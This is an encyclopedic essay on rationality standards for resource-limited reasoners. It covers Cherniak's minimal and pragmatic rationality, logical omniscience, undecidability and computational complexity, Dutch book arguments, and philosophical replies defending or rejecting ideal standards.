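# Minimal rationality, feasible inference and logical induction: standards for reasoners with limited resources

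## What perfect rationality demands and why finite reasoners fall short

Theories of rationality describe how a reasoner's beliefs ought to fit together and guide its actions. Philosophers, logicians and economists have mostly described a perfect reasoner, who believes everything that follows from its beliefs, never holds conflicting beliefs, and picks whichever action best serves its desires given its beliefs. No human or computer can do this, because reasoning takes time and memory, and every physical reasoner has a limited supply of both. Some philosophers conclude that a weaker standard applies to finite reasoners, while others hold that the perfect standard still applies and finite reasoners fail to meet it.

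### Closure and consistency

In *Minimal Rationality* (1981), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak treats a reasoner's beliefs as a set of sentences and an inference as the addition of a sentence to that set. One sentence is a logical consequence of others if it must be true whenever they are all true. A belief set has deductive closure when it contains every logical consequence of its members. It is consistent when all its members could be true together. Consistency rules out hidden conflicts as well as open ones. A person who believes "it is raining", "if it rains, the dam will break" and "the dam will not break" has inconsistent beliefs, although no two of the three sentences conflict.

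Without the last of those sentences, two beliefs remain, which Cherniak uses as an example. Their useful consequence is that the dam will break. But they also imply that it is raining and it is raining, that it is raining and it is raining and it is raining, and so on forever.

One might object that these are a single belief in different words. Suppose, then, that two sentences count as the same consequence whenever they are true in exactly the same circumstances. If the reasoner can speak only of the rain and the dam, eight consequences remain:

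- it is raining and the dam will break
- it is raining
- the dam will break
- at least one of the two is true
- if it rains, the dam will break
- if the dam breaks, it is raining
- either both are true or neither is
- the empty truth that it is either raining or not

If the reasoner also has a sentence about something unrelated, such as "the train is late", the eight consequences become 64. With two unrelated sentences there are 4,096, and with eight there are about 10²³¹. There are 2ⁿ ways for *n* simple sentences to be true or false, and the two beliefs exclude three quarters of these combinations. Each consequence excludes some selection of the combinations that the beliefs exclude, and every selection gives a different consequence. For *n* = 10 the beliefs exclude 768 combinations, which allows 2⁷⁶⁸ selections. A language that can talk about every whole number has infinitely many simple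 sentences, so the beliefs have infinitely many consequences. Cherniak adds that most consequences of a belief are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime, much less understand.

### Logical omniscience

Cherniak's named target is the epistemic logic of Jaakko Hintikka, a Finnish philosopher whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave the logic of "she knows that" and "she believes that" its modern form. For Hintikka, what a person knows rules out some scenarios and leaves others open. Before she looks outside, scenarios with rain and scenarios without it are both open to her, and seeing rain through the window rules out the dry ones. A person knows a sentence if it is true in every scenario still open to her.

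Suppose that she knows *p*, and that *q* follows from *p*. Then *p* is true in every open scenario. Because each scenario obeys the laws of logic, *q* is also true in every open scenario, and by the definition she knows *q*. This holds however long *q* is and however little skill she has at logic. Hintikka did not want this consequence. The same construction for belief yields a reasoner who believes every logical truth and every consequence of what she believes. Philosophers call this property logical omniscience, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* it is the principal complaint against the whole approach. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, distinguishes seven conditions that go under the name. The one that looks mildest is that anyone who knows a conjunction knows both its parts. The strongest is that anyone who knows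 a sentence knows whatever it entails, and it implies the other six.

Hintikka acknowledged in 1962 that a person "may fail to see that *p* entails *q*", but replied that the logic describes what a person can defend. If somebody could show her, by an argument she would accept, that *q* follows from what she says she knows, it would be irrational of her to keep saying that she does not know whether *q*. Jago objects that this test and the logic give different results. Some sentences are too long for any physical creature to parse, so she would accept no argument about them, yet the logic implies that she knows them. Hintikka could instead require only that a proof exist, whether or not she could follow it. The test would then agree with the logic, but only because it would repeat the definition of logical consequence, and it would give no reason to think that a knower ought to meet it.

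Later logicians changed the formal systems so that they could describe a person who misses a consequence. Hintikka himself came to allow "impossible" worlds, which contain contradictions too subtle for the reasoner to detect. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern separated implicit knowledge, which is closed under consequence, from explicit knowledge, which includes only sentences the reasoner is aware of. These systems don't determine whether a person who misses a consequence has reasoned badly, and philosophers disagree about that.

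### Infinity, undecidability and running time

Cherniak calls having fixed limits on cognitive capacity and time the finitary predicament. Even a creature with the resources of the whole galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would be in this predicament, so it does not depend on the peculiarities of the human brain. Three separate obstacles keep such a creature from logical omniscience, and they call for different remedies.

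The most obvious problem with requiring a reasoner to believe every consequence of its beliefs is that there are infinitely many, so no finite memory can list them. This alone is not very damaging, because a reasoner might store a few beliefs and work out the rest on request, much as a person who can add doesn't need to memorise every sum. Perhaps closure should mean only that the reasoner can tell, for any sentence put to it, whether that sentence follows from its beliefs.

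If a reasoner's beliefs use the full resources of first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", even unlimited time and memory would not give it a mechanical way to decide which formulas are valid. A formula is valid if it is true under every interpretation. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no mechanical procedure can take any first-order formula and always answer correctly, after finitely many steps, whether it is valid. Alan Turing reached the same result, known as the undecidability of first-order logic, independently. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* reconstructs the argument, each of them defined a mathematical model of computation, argued informally that the model captures every step-by-step method, and then proved that no procedure in the model decides validity. A machine can still search through all proofs in order, and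 it will eventually find one if the formula is valid. If the formula is not valid, the search may run forever without ever showing that no proof exists.

Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if", is decidable, because one can try every combination of truth and falsehood for the simple sentences and check whether any combination makes all the beliefs true. The obstacle here is time. Complexity theorists measure a method by the number of steps it takes, in the worst case, on an input of a given size. Size means the length of the input as written down, so the size of a number is how many digits it has rather than its value. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers needs at most about five divisions per decimal digit. Looking for a number's factors by trying every smaller number takes about as many divisions as the number's value, and a number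 with only 60 binary digits is larger than the age of the universe in seconds.

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of size *n* is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, so that each additional unit of input doubles the work. The figures in the table are for a machine that performs a billion steps a second.

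| Input size *n* | Time for *n*³ steps | Time for 2ⁿ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 microsecond | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 27 microseconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 | 0.2 milliseconds | 37 years |
| 100 | 1 millisecond | 40 trillion years |

A machine a thousand times faster would add only about ten to the input size that the exponential method can handle in a given time. For this reason, theorists usually treat polynomial time as a proxy for feasible computation, a convention that goes back to Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds in 1965. The proxy is rough, since a method that needs *n*¹⁰⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is not feasible in practice.

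Checking a set of propositional beliefs for consistency is the satisfiability problem. It belongs to NP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has an easily checked proof, here an assignment of truth values that makes all the beliefs true. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin showed in the early 1970s that satisfiability is also NP-complete, meaning that every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time test for consistency would therefore give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP, and whether such a method exists is the open question of whether P equals NP. Testing whether a sentence follows from a set of beliefs is no easier, because it follows exactly when adding its denial makes the set inconsistent.

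Nobody has proved that these problems need exponential time. A conjecture called the exponential-time hypothesis says that a restricted form of satisfiability does. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. Refuting the hypothesis does not by itself supply a polynomial-time method, because some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential.

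### Having beliefs and reasoning well

So no finite reasoner is logically omniscient. The implications depend on whether the standard was meant to be constitutive or normative. A constitutive standard is a condition that a creature must meet to count as having beliefs at all, while a normative standard is one that a believer must meet to reason as it ought.

A man who lives below a dam wants to stay alive and appears to believe both that it is raining and that rain will break the dam, yet he stays in his chair. If he is usually quick to draw such conclusions, he has made a mistake, perhaps a fatal one, and violated a normative standard. But if he never draws any conclusion from these supposed beliefs, however obvious or urgent, and nothing he does ever depends on them, it is hard to see what makes them his beliefs. He then fails a constitutive standard, one for having the beliefs at all,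 and "irrational" is the wrong word for that failure.

Perfect rationality requires a person's beliefs to be deductively closed. No one's beliefs are, yet people have beliefs, so perfect rationality cannot be a condition of having them. The only way to avoid this conclusion is to say that talk of human beliefs is never literally true. Cherniak takes a view of this kind to be implicit in the work of Daniel Dennett, who treated beliefs as a useful device for predicting behaviour.

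The normative standard can't be refuted as quickly. A standard can be correct even if everybody falls short of it, just as perfect accuracy remains the aim of an instrument-maker who will never achieve it. Moving from "nobody can" to "nobody ought to" requires a further premise, usually the principle that "ought" implies "can", and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* reports serious resistance to applying that principle to belief. Cherniak thought that perfect standards owe much of their appeal to a failure to separate the descriptive and normative questions. Critics of perfect standards sometimes confuse them too, when they treat the impossibility of omniscience as enough to settle the normative question.

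### Dutch books

Belief also comes in degrees, and the usual perfect standard for these is the probability calculus. The best-known argument for this standard is about betting. Suppose a woman believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow, and also to degree 0.6 that it will not. If her degrees of belief fix the prices she thinks fair, she will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. If a bookmaker sells her both, she spends $1.20 and gets back $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that a Dutch book can be made against any prices that violate the axioms of probability. Given suitable limits on the bets allowed, none can be made against prices that obey them.

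One of those axioms, in its stronger form, again requires omniscience because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. Suppose the woman assigns 0.9 to a complicated logical truth that she has not managed to prove. The bookmaker buys a $1 ticket on it from her for 90 cents. She is certain to lose ten cents, since the sentence cannot be false. By Church's theorem, there is no general method for deciding which sentences she should price at $1.

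She may not have done anything wrong. She could have declined to bet, and if she had no evidence either way about the sentence, a middling degree of belief seems more reasonable than certainty. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara pointed out in 1979 that exploiting her may require the bookmaker to know a very complicated logical truth. The threat of a guaranteed loss is weak if nobody knows enough to arrange it.

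### Four answers

Cherniak lowers both standards. On his account, a creature has beliefs if it makes some of the inferences that would serve its desires, and it reasons well if it makes the useful inferences that it is able to make. Defenders of the ideal reply that closure, consistency and the probability axioms still define perfect rationality, and that human limits explain or excuse our failure to meet that standard without changing it. A third group, drawn largely from economics and computer science, evaluates the reasoning procedure instead of the set of beliefs, and counts a procedure as rational if it makes the best use of the time and memory available. Logical induction, the most mathematical of the four, keeps the betting test but limits the computing power of those who bet against the reasoner. The reasoner's probabilities pass if no trader that computes in polynomial time can make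 unlimited gains from them while risking only a limited loss.

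## Cherniak's minimal rationality

Cherniak begins with the everyday practice of predicting what people will do from what they believe and want. In his example, from a Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden in a room. While she is next door, he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire". She runs in to rescue the photograph, and Holmes sees where it was hidden. He predicted this without knowing anything about her nervous system. He assumed that she wanted to keep the photograph, believed that fire would destroy it, and would act accordingly.

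Holmes assumed that she was rational when he counted on this, and Cherniak asks how strong such an assumption has to be. Holmes needed her beliefs to affect her actions, but he did not need her to reason flawlessly.

### The conditions for having beliefs

Cherniak calls an action apparently appropriate if, according to the agent's own beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. Running to save the photograph was apparently appropriate even though there was no fire. His minimal general rationality condition is that an agent with a given set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions. He offers this as a necessary condition for having those beliefs and desires, and derives his other conditions from it.

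On its own, the condition is too easy to meet. A creature that moved at random would eventually do something appropriate to any beliefs we attributed to it. Cherniak therefore also requires "negative rationality", which means that the agent must refrain from enough of the inappropriate actions. The condition also covers what the agent would do in other circumstances. If the woman would have run to the same spot without any smoke, her running there is poor evidence that she believed there was a fire.

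To act on beliefs, one has to draw conclusions from them. Cherniak's minimal inference condition is that a believer would make some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently appropriate. Here an inference is sound if its conclusion follows from the beliefs, even if the beliefs are false. He divides the condition into an ability to choose and an ability to succeed. The believer must undertake some of the inferences that would help it decide what to do, and it must complete some of those it undertakes.

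The man below the dam could fail in either way. He might keep drawing trivial conclusions, such as "it is raining and it is raining", and never ask what the rain will do to the dam. Or he might ask the question and be unable to put his two beliefs together. Cherniak holds that someone who always failed like this would have no beliefs at all. In practice the two abilities overlap, because a long proof requires a good choice of intermediate steps, and choosing well takes some reasoning. But not every choice can depend on reasoning, because each would then require further inferences without end. Cherniak therefore attributes most of the choosing to unconscious mechanisms that come from learning or natural selection.

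None of this requires language. When a small child acts appropriately because of its beliefs and desires, Cherniak counts the action as the child's conclusion that the action is desirable.

His minimal consistency condition has the same form. An agent would eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of the inconsistencies that arose among its beliefs. Without this condition, Holmes's opponent might believe both that fire destroys photographs and that it does not, and Holmes could not tell which belief she would act on. Forbidding only open contradictions would not be enough, because hidden ones cause the same trouble. But requiring complete consistency would disqualify everybody. Donald Davidson, a philosopher who held that we can attribute beliefs only to creatures we find largely rational, doubted that anything could convince us that a man preferred *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, and *c* to *a*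 at the same time. Cherniak replies that people often speak and act in ways that such preferences explain best.

Even an open and deliberate contradiction can leave a person's other beliefs in place. Thagard and Nisbett (1983), in *Rationality and Charity*, cite a sentence in which the philosopher Hegel wrote that a moving thing is, at the same moment, here and not here. They argue that Hegel uses the German words for "and" and "not" so familiarly that a translator should take him to mean what he wrote, rather than look for a more charitable reading. Nobody concludes from the sentence that Hegel had no beliefs.

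### The argument by elimination

Cherniak argues for these conditions by ruling out the alternatives. Having beliefs must require no rationality, or perfect rationality, or something in between.

The assent theory requires no rationality, since it holds that a person believes exactly the statements he would affirm. Bertrand Russell held a version in which the assent is inward, so that believing a proposition consists of having it in mind with a "feeling of assent". On such a theory, Holmes's opponent could affirm that the house is on fire, that fire destroys photographs and that she wants hers, and then do anything. Every action would be equally likely, so no behaviour could count against the claim that she has these beliefs.

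The ideal inference condition is at the other extreme. It requires a believer to make all the sound inferences that are apparently appropriate. This is weaker than deductive closure, because it does not require useless inferences, such as the inference from "it is raining" to "it is raining and it is raining". Cherniak shows that it is still far too strong with Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and holds that every even number greater than two is the sum of two prime numbers. He states the example in second-order logic, which can generalise about properties of numbers as well as about numbers. In that logic the accepted axioms of arithmetic settle every arithmetical question, so either the conjecture or its denial follows from them. Many people who accept the axioms have wanted all their lives to know which, so they have a sound and useful inference to make. Nobody had made it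 when Cherniak wrote, yet nobody concluded that mathematicians do not believe the axioms.

The Goldbach case shows that we do not apply the ideal condition when we attribute beliefs. Cherniak adds that we would be foolish to start, since no human would then count as having beliefs and we would lose our only practical method of predicting one another. A creature that met the condition would find most of mathematics trivial, so we do not fail to meet it merely through carelessness. A finite creature that wanted to survive would be irrational to try to meet it, because it would have better things to do than make sure that all its actions were appropriate.

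Economists have defended perfect rationality as a harmless simplification, like the sizeless, perfectly elastic molecules in the theory of gases. Cherniak thinks that in many situations a better comparison is phlogiston theory, which explained burning by the release of a substance that does not exist. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, defends him by distinguishing simplifications that a theorist can reverse from those that destroy essential structure. A physicist who ignores air resistance can add it back later. But a reasoner who already has every conclusion never has to choose what to think about, so a theory of such reasoners leaves out the ability to choose well, which is half of Cherniak's inference condition.

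Rejecting both extremes leaves the requirement that a creature make some, but not all, useful inferences. This range is wide, since it includes creatures that make almost none of them and creatures that make almost all. Cherniak lowers the upper limit by arguing that having beliefs cannot require a creature to make even every useful inference it is able to make. People are forgetful and careless, so they would fail this test too, and attributing beliefs to them would again be useless for predicting their behavior.

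Cherniak also infers what it takes to have beliefs from what makes them useful to an observer. Someone who thinks a belief could exist without ever affecting behaviour will not accept that step. His conclusion is safest in the conditional form he gives it near the end of his paper: if a theory of belief has empirical content, applies to finite creatures and is usable by finite creatures, it must credit believers with some, but not ideal, logical ability.

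### Prediction from mistakes

In 1989 the philosopher Stephen Stich agreed with Cherniak that his predecessors had set the rationality requirement much too high. But Stich was sceptical of the lower limit, the claim that attributing beliefs to a creature is useless for prediction unless the creature has some minimal deductive and inductive ability, though he did not pursue the objection.

Thagard and Nisbett describe psychologists who predict behaviour from people's errors. In one experiment, subjects compared a hospital that has about 15 births a day with one that has about 45. They said that an unusual proportion of boys was no more likely at the small hospital. It is more likely there, because small samples vary more. If boys and girls are equally likely, more than 60 per cent of the babies will be boys on about 15 per cent of days at the small hospital and about 7 per cent of days at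 the large one. A psychologist who knows that people neglect sample size can predict their answer without assuming that they reason correctly. Thagard and Nisbett conclude, against Dennett, that a theorist can discover by experiment which faulty rule of thumb a person uses and then explain the person's behaviour with it. They would call people irrational only when empirical evidence supports an account of what those people are doing when they break the rules of correct reasoning.

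This evidence refutes the ideal condition more clearly than the minimal one. To predict that subjects will answer the hospital question wrongly, the psychologist still assumes that they understand it, want to answer it and report the conclusion they reach. The psychologist therefore credits them with many ordinary, successful inferences and one bad one. The case would be different if all of a subject's inferences were bad, but the experiments include no such subject.

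Thagard and Nisbett also quote Stich, who gives a different account of the limit. Stich held that when we attribute beliefs to a creature, we presuppose that it resembles us in relevant ways. An error undermines the attribution only if we can't imagine making it ourselves. On this account, the creature has to be similar to the observer, and it needs some logical ability only because people happen to have it. The two accounts give different results for a creature that makes many useful inferences but can't make any of the ones that are easy for us. Cherniak would count it as a believer, but on Stich's account it might be too strange for us to describe in terms of beliefs.

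### Pragmatic rationality

Cherniak's requirement that a person make "some inferences" is a condition for having beliefs, not advice on how to reason. The norm in his paper, which he calls pragmatic rationality, is much stricter. It requires a person to make all the sound inferences that are both feasible for her and apparently useful, and only those.

It is easy to confuse pragmatic rationality with the condition that Cherniak calls minimal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists minimal rationality among proposals for "changing the normative standard", which describes pragmatic rationality but not the minimal condition. Fink's *A constitutive account of ‘rationality requires’* correctly treats the minimal condition as part of what makes a creature an agent.

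One of Cherniak's examples shows how the two differ. A mathematician has proved that *p* implies *q* and has used the result several times. She has now proved *p* and needs *q* to finish another proof, but she has not noticed that *q* follows from what she has proved. The inference is sound, very easy and exactly what she needs, so her oversight violates pragmatic rationality, but it gives no reason to doubt that she believes *p*.

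In another respect, pragmatic rationality is far more lenient than Hintikka's standard. Cherniak allows that a person who misses a consequence of her beliefs may be open to criticism for a kind of inconsistency, but holds that she may still be rational given her practical limits. Before criticising her, we have to ask whether she could have reached the conclusion and whether, in her own view, it would have been useful to her. Most of the sound inferences a person could make at a given moment are worthless, and rationality requires her to leave them alone, because she could waste her whole life on them and would probably die early.

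Cherniak ends his paper with a diagram of nested sets of inferences. The table lists these sets from largest to smallest, and the last column gives, for each set, an inference that belongs to it but not necessarily to the next one down.

| Inferences from a person's beliefs | Condition that requires them | Example lost in the next row |
|---|---|---|
| All, sound or unsound | None | The dam will break, so it must be raining |
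| All sound ones | Deductive closure | It is raining, so it is raining and it is raining |
| All sound and apparently useful ones | Ideal inference condition | Settling Goldbach's conjecture, for someone who longs to know |
| All sound, apparently useful and feasible ones | Pragmatic rationality | The mathematician's overlooked step |
| Enough of these to have beliefs | Minimal inference condition | All that remain |
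| None | Assent theory | |

Cherniak further divides the minimal inference condition because he expects a person to make more inferences from beliefs they have in mind together than from beliefs scattered in memory.

The word "all" in the norm causes a difficulty when time is short. Suppose the man below the dam has one minute, which is enough to work out which road will flood first or which neighbour has a boat, but not both. Each inference is feasible and useful, so if we apply the norm to one inference at a time, he violates it whatever he does. Cherniak's remarks about wasted time suggest that an inference should count as useful only when it does not displace something better. They cover the case where one inference is worthless and the other vital, but they give no way to rank two valuable inferences. That requires an account of how a reasoner should divide its time.

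### Dennett and the pass mark

Dennett objected to any standard of rationality below perfection. Suppose we expect a believer to accept only some consequences of its beliefs. Dennett asked what could justify our choice of those consequences, and whether the choice would hold for everyone on earth or only for a narrower group, such as ten-year-old girls.

For Cherniak, which inferences a subject must make to count as having beliefs depends on that subject's psychology. People find some inferences easier than others, and they call some beliefs to mind together more readily than others. Anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs already relies on rough knowledge of both. We are surprised when a person misses an easy inference, but not a hard one. If an inference would take a human being longer than the time left before the heat death of the universe, failing to make it does not count against her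 having beliefs. Her behaviour remains intelligible because her limited resources explain the failure.

From the answer we can learn which failures matter most for a given subject, but not how many of them a creature can commit and still have beliefs. Cherniak doesn't think there is an exact number. He defends this vagueness with the example of a fragile antique chair. Measuring exactly how much weight the chair can bear would take time, and the result might come too late, whereas "it's fragile" is enough to stop someone from sitting on it. A vague concept of belief can likewise support predictions in clear cases, even if it doesn't settle whether a borderline creature has beliefs.

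Dennett also argued by analogy with an imaginary population of poor chess players, whose games contain, on average, three illegal moves that neither player notices. We would say that they play ordinary chess and break its rules, not that they play a variant with a rule that permits three illegal moves. Similarly, he argued, no rule excuses people who fail to believe a consequence of their beliefs.

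The analogy fails as an objection to the constitutive claim. The poor players are playing chess despite their illegal moves, while people who pushed the pieces about at random would not be. To count as a chess player, one has to follow the rules well enough, and Cherniak proposes the same kind of condition for believers. The analogy bears instead on the normative claim, because it implies that every missed consequence is a mistake, just as every illegal move is. The comparison is weaker here because a chess player can easily obey all the rules, whereas a reasoner cannot draw every consequence, however hard they try, and would be foolish to draw most of those within reach.

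Dennett concluded that to predict what an imperfect believer will actually do, we must stop talking about beliefs and describe how the believer works. Cherniak observes that Dennett seemed to retreat from this conclusion in later work, though not from the ideal of rationality behind it.

### Whether any inference is compulsory

In the paper on minimal rationality, Cherniak left open whether any inference is so basic that every believer must be able to make it. An obvious candidate is modus ponens, the step from "if *A* then *B*" and *A* to *B*. In a companion paper, *Feasible Inferences* (1981), he answers that an agent must be able to make some inferences but need not be able to make any particular one. He describes an agent's logical competence as having a cluster structure, and he holds that very little of what we know about which inferences humans find easy applies to all possible agents.

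Evnine (2001), in *The Universality of Logic*, objects that philosophers have accepted this much too quickly. If nothing but psychology determines which inferences a creature finds easy, there could be a creature whose order of difficulty was the reverse of ours. It might be capable of advanced logic and yet be unable to get from "*A* and *B*" to *A*. Evnine argues that certain logical abilities come with being rational. Because philosophers disagree about what rationality is, the arguments take a conditional form, each starting from something that a rational creature can plausibly do:

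- A creature that can grasp a theory, in the modest sense of having a view about some part of its world, must be able to take several propositions together as a unit. What makes it that unit is precisely which propositions belong to it. The creature must therefore be able to pass from the whole to each part and from the parts to the whole, which are the standard inferences for "and".
- A creature that makes inferences and understands what it is doing must see the conclusion as depending on the premises. For this it needs some concept of "if" that allows modus ponens.
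- A creature that deliberates has to treat its options as excluding one another, so it needs a concept of "either this or that, but not both".
- A creature that deliberates about whether or not to do something needs a concept of "not". Evnine concedes that this argument comes close to assuming its conclusion.

The list is shorter than a logic textbook's. It omits the inference from *A* to "*A* or *B*", for instance, because Evnine assumes that normal human adults are rational, and experiments show that many people reject this inference even after instruction.

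Cherniak and Evnine disagree partly because their conditions apply to different creatures. Cherniak's condition applies to anything that has beliefs, including a child who cannot yet talk. Evnine's conditions also require a creature to grasp theories, deliberate, understand its own inferences and have concepts of truth and falsity. Evnine thinks that, among known creatures, almost certainly only normal, reasonably mature human beings meet them all. So it could be true both that no inference is compulsory for believers in general and that several are compulsory for mature reasoners. The second claim would still rule out Cherniak's more exotic possibilities, such as the expert logician who cannot use modus ponens, if the logician deliberates and understands inferences as we do.

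Refuting Cherniak's claim about all believers would require showing that anyone who has beliefs must also meet some of the other conditions. Evnine mentions an argument of Davidson's that would show this. Davidson held that a creature cannot have beliefs without the concept of belief, and cannot have that concept without the concept of truth. If the argument also covers falsity, then any believer must have something like negation. Evnine finds this promising but does not defend it, and its first step is hard to reconcile with the view that very young children have beliefs.

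Evnine also disputes Cherniak's account of what it takes to have a logical concept. As Evnine reads him, Cherniak holds that a creature has the concept "and" if it accepts some of the inferences that are valid for "and", so two creatures could share the concept without accepting any of the same inferences. Evnine finds this implausibly broad. If a creature never infers *A* from "*A* and *B*", it is hard to say what would show that it was thinking "*A* and *B*". Evnine adds that Cherniak's only support for the view is the claim that no inference is universal, so he can't use the view to defend that claim.

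Evnine's thesis is about abilities, so philosophers who dispute an inference are not counterexamples to it. They can dispute the inference in a few unusual cases and still make it without effort in all the others. Garancini (2024) cites some who argue that modus ponens fails in certain cases, and one who argues the same about the step from *A* and *B* separately to "*A* and *B*".

Evnine's universal abilities would also help with a problem in Cherniak's answer to Dennett. That answer relies on knowing what the subject finds easy. We already know this about other people, but with an unfamiliar creature we would have to discover its beliefs and its logical abilities at the same time. Evnine similarly points out that when translating an unknown language, advice to preserve whatever is obvious to the speakers is of little use until the translation has succeeded. If some inferences were obvious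 to every rational creature, an interpreter could start from those. Evnine counts J. Biro and K. Ludwig's *Are There More Than Minimal A Priori Limits on Irrationality?* (1994) among the few other explicit arguments against Cherniak's position.

These arguments all concern the constitutive claim. Even if every believer had to use modus ponens, we could still ask which conclusions a believer ought to draw with it, and Cherniak could give the same answer as before.

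### Refusing to think

In *Criteria of Rationality and the Problem of Logical Sloth*, Kukla (1991) objects to the normative claim. Rationality requires us at least to remove incoherences among our beliefs when we become aware of them, but this requirement gives no ground for criticising someone who refuses to look for incoherences or to deliberate at all. Kukla considers and rejects several stronger conditions, and concludes that there are at present no good arguments against logical sloth.

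Pragmatic rationality provides such an argument against ordinary laziness, but not against someone who is convinced that thinking never does any good. If the man below the dam thinks it would help him to know what the rain will do, and he could easily work it out, then he ought to. But if he is convinced that thinking is always useless, then by his own beliefs no inference would help to satisfy his desires. No inference is then apparently useful, so he violates no requirement by staying in his chair.

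Cherniak measures usefulness by the agent's own beliefs because assuming that those beliefs are always correct would be another extreme idealisation. He adds that they are still subject to a consistency constraint, which helps if the man's contempt for thinking conflicts with another of his beliefs, such as a memory of an occasion when thinking saved his life. But he might have to think to notice the conflict, and he refuses to think. A defender of deductive closure can criticise the man more directly, because he did not draw the conclusion that followed from his beliefs.

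## The view that the ideal standard still holds

Defenders of the ideal standard find fault with the man below the dam simply because he has missed a consequence of his beliefs. They would say something similar about a mathematician who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but has not settled Goldbach's conjecture, although they would not blame her. They can agree with Cherniak that both people have beliefs. But they claim that closure and consistency still define perfect reasoning, so anyone who falls short is less than perfectly rational, even if no finite creature could have done better.

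### Ignorance of logic and ignorance of facts

Defenders of this view have to explain why perfection in logic is part of rationality when perfect knowledge of everything else is not. Richard Foley objected in 1993 that if logical omniscience is an ideal we can approach more or less closely, so is knowing every fact about the world. Yet nobody thinks a person is irrational merely because she does not know the population of Lima.

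David Christensen answered this objection with an example in *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004). Kelly knows that a grizzly cub is close by and that being close to one is dangerous, but she does not put the two facts together. Cherry also knows that grizzly cubs mean danger, but she does not know that Kelly is near one. Neither concludes that Kelly is in danger, but only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argues that a thinker who never made Kelly's kind of mistake would be logically omniscient. Such a thinker could still be as ignorant as Cherry about where the cubs are.

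In *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, Smithies (2015) defends this argument with a second comparison. If a demon gave someone false sensory experiences, she could be entirely wrong about her surroundings and still be rational. But if the demon made contradictions seem true to her and she believed them, it would have damaged her rationality.

Both comparisons involve very easy logic. Cherniak would criticise Kelly too, because the inference she missed was feasible and would have been useful to her. To defend logical omniscience as the standard, Christensen must also show that failing to find a thousand-page proof is the same kind of mistake as Kelly's, and the bear example does not show this.

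Smithies supports the claim with a theory of justification. Experience justifies a belief about the weather, but a belief in a logical truth is justified by the logical truth itself. Everyone therefore already has justification to believe every logical truth, including those that nobody has proved. If one person proves a theorem and another guesses it, they have equal justification for believing it, but only the first has used that justification. Someone who has not found a proof is thus failing to use a justification she has. Philosophers who think a person has a justification only if she is able to use it will reject the theory, and therefore also the extension from Kelly's mistake to the thousand-page proof.

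### The argument from inability

The most familiar objection to an ideal standard is that nobody can meet it. Smithies sets the objection out as an argument, which in shortened form has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If rationality requires logical omniscience, then a person ought to be logically omniscient.
2. If a person ought to be logically omniscient, then she can be.
3. Nobody can be logically omniscient.
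4. Therefore, rationality does not require logical omniscience.

Premise 3 is hard to dispute, even if the requirement is limited to sentences that the person can understand. People understand Goldbach's conjecture without being able to tell whether it follows from the axioms.

The other two premises depend on the idea that rationality never requires what a person cannot do. The idea is most convincing for actions. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a ten-ton truck has pinned a man to the ground, and an onlooker who cannot lift the truck has no duty to lift it. Beliefs seem to be different. A mother may be psychologically unable to believe that her son committed a crime, but if the evidence shows that he did, most of us would still say she ought to believe it. Smithies mentions patients with Capgras delusion, who believe that an impostor has replaced their spouse.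 They cannot give up the belief, but it is still irrational.

A critic of the ideal could reply that most people can do what the mother and the patients fail to do. If "can" means what a normal human being can do, the principle still excuses everyone from omniscience. Smithies asks why a requirement that can apply to individuals who are unable to meet it could not also apply to a whole species that is unable to meet it.

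Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* raises a different difficulty for the critic. Ordinary standards excuse people for thinking slowly and forgetting things, but not for bias or delusion. The universality of slowness and forgetfulness can't explain this difference, since many biases are universal too. Nor can the fact that people can train themselves to be less biased, since they can also train their memories and practise logic. Carr concludes that the line between limitations that excuse and limitations that don't is a matter of convention or context, and that only the ideal standard can do without such a line. This shows that ordinary standards are vague, but Cherniak already accepts vagueness in the concept of belief. Vague standards still have clear cases, such as listing 2⁷⁶⁸ consequences, which is beyond human beings whatever the convention.

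Defenders of the ideal can answer the argument by rejecting either of its first two premises. William Alston's view suggests rejecting premise 1, because he held that we can evaluate people against an ideal without requiring them to meet it. A chess move that loses by force forty moves later is bad even if no human could have seen why, and we can call it bad without requiring anyone to see that far ahead. In Christensen's words, "we need not grade on effort". Richard Feldman's view suggests rejecting premise 2, because he held that some obligations come with a role, regardless of the person's ability. Even a clumsy juggler ought to keep the balls in the air, and believers likewise ought to believe correctly.

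Smithies thinks the argument depends on using "ought" in two senses. In the thin sense, a person ought to do whatever the standard counts as best, even if she can't. In the thick sense, she ought to do only what we could fairly blame her for not doing, which must be something she can do. Premise 1 is true only in the thin sense and premise 2 only in the thick sense, so the argument fails on either reading. A person who isn't omniscient fails to do what she ought in the thin sense, but we can't fairly blame her for it.

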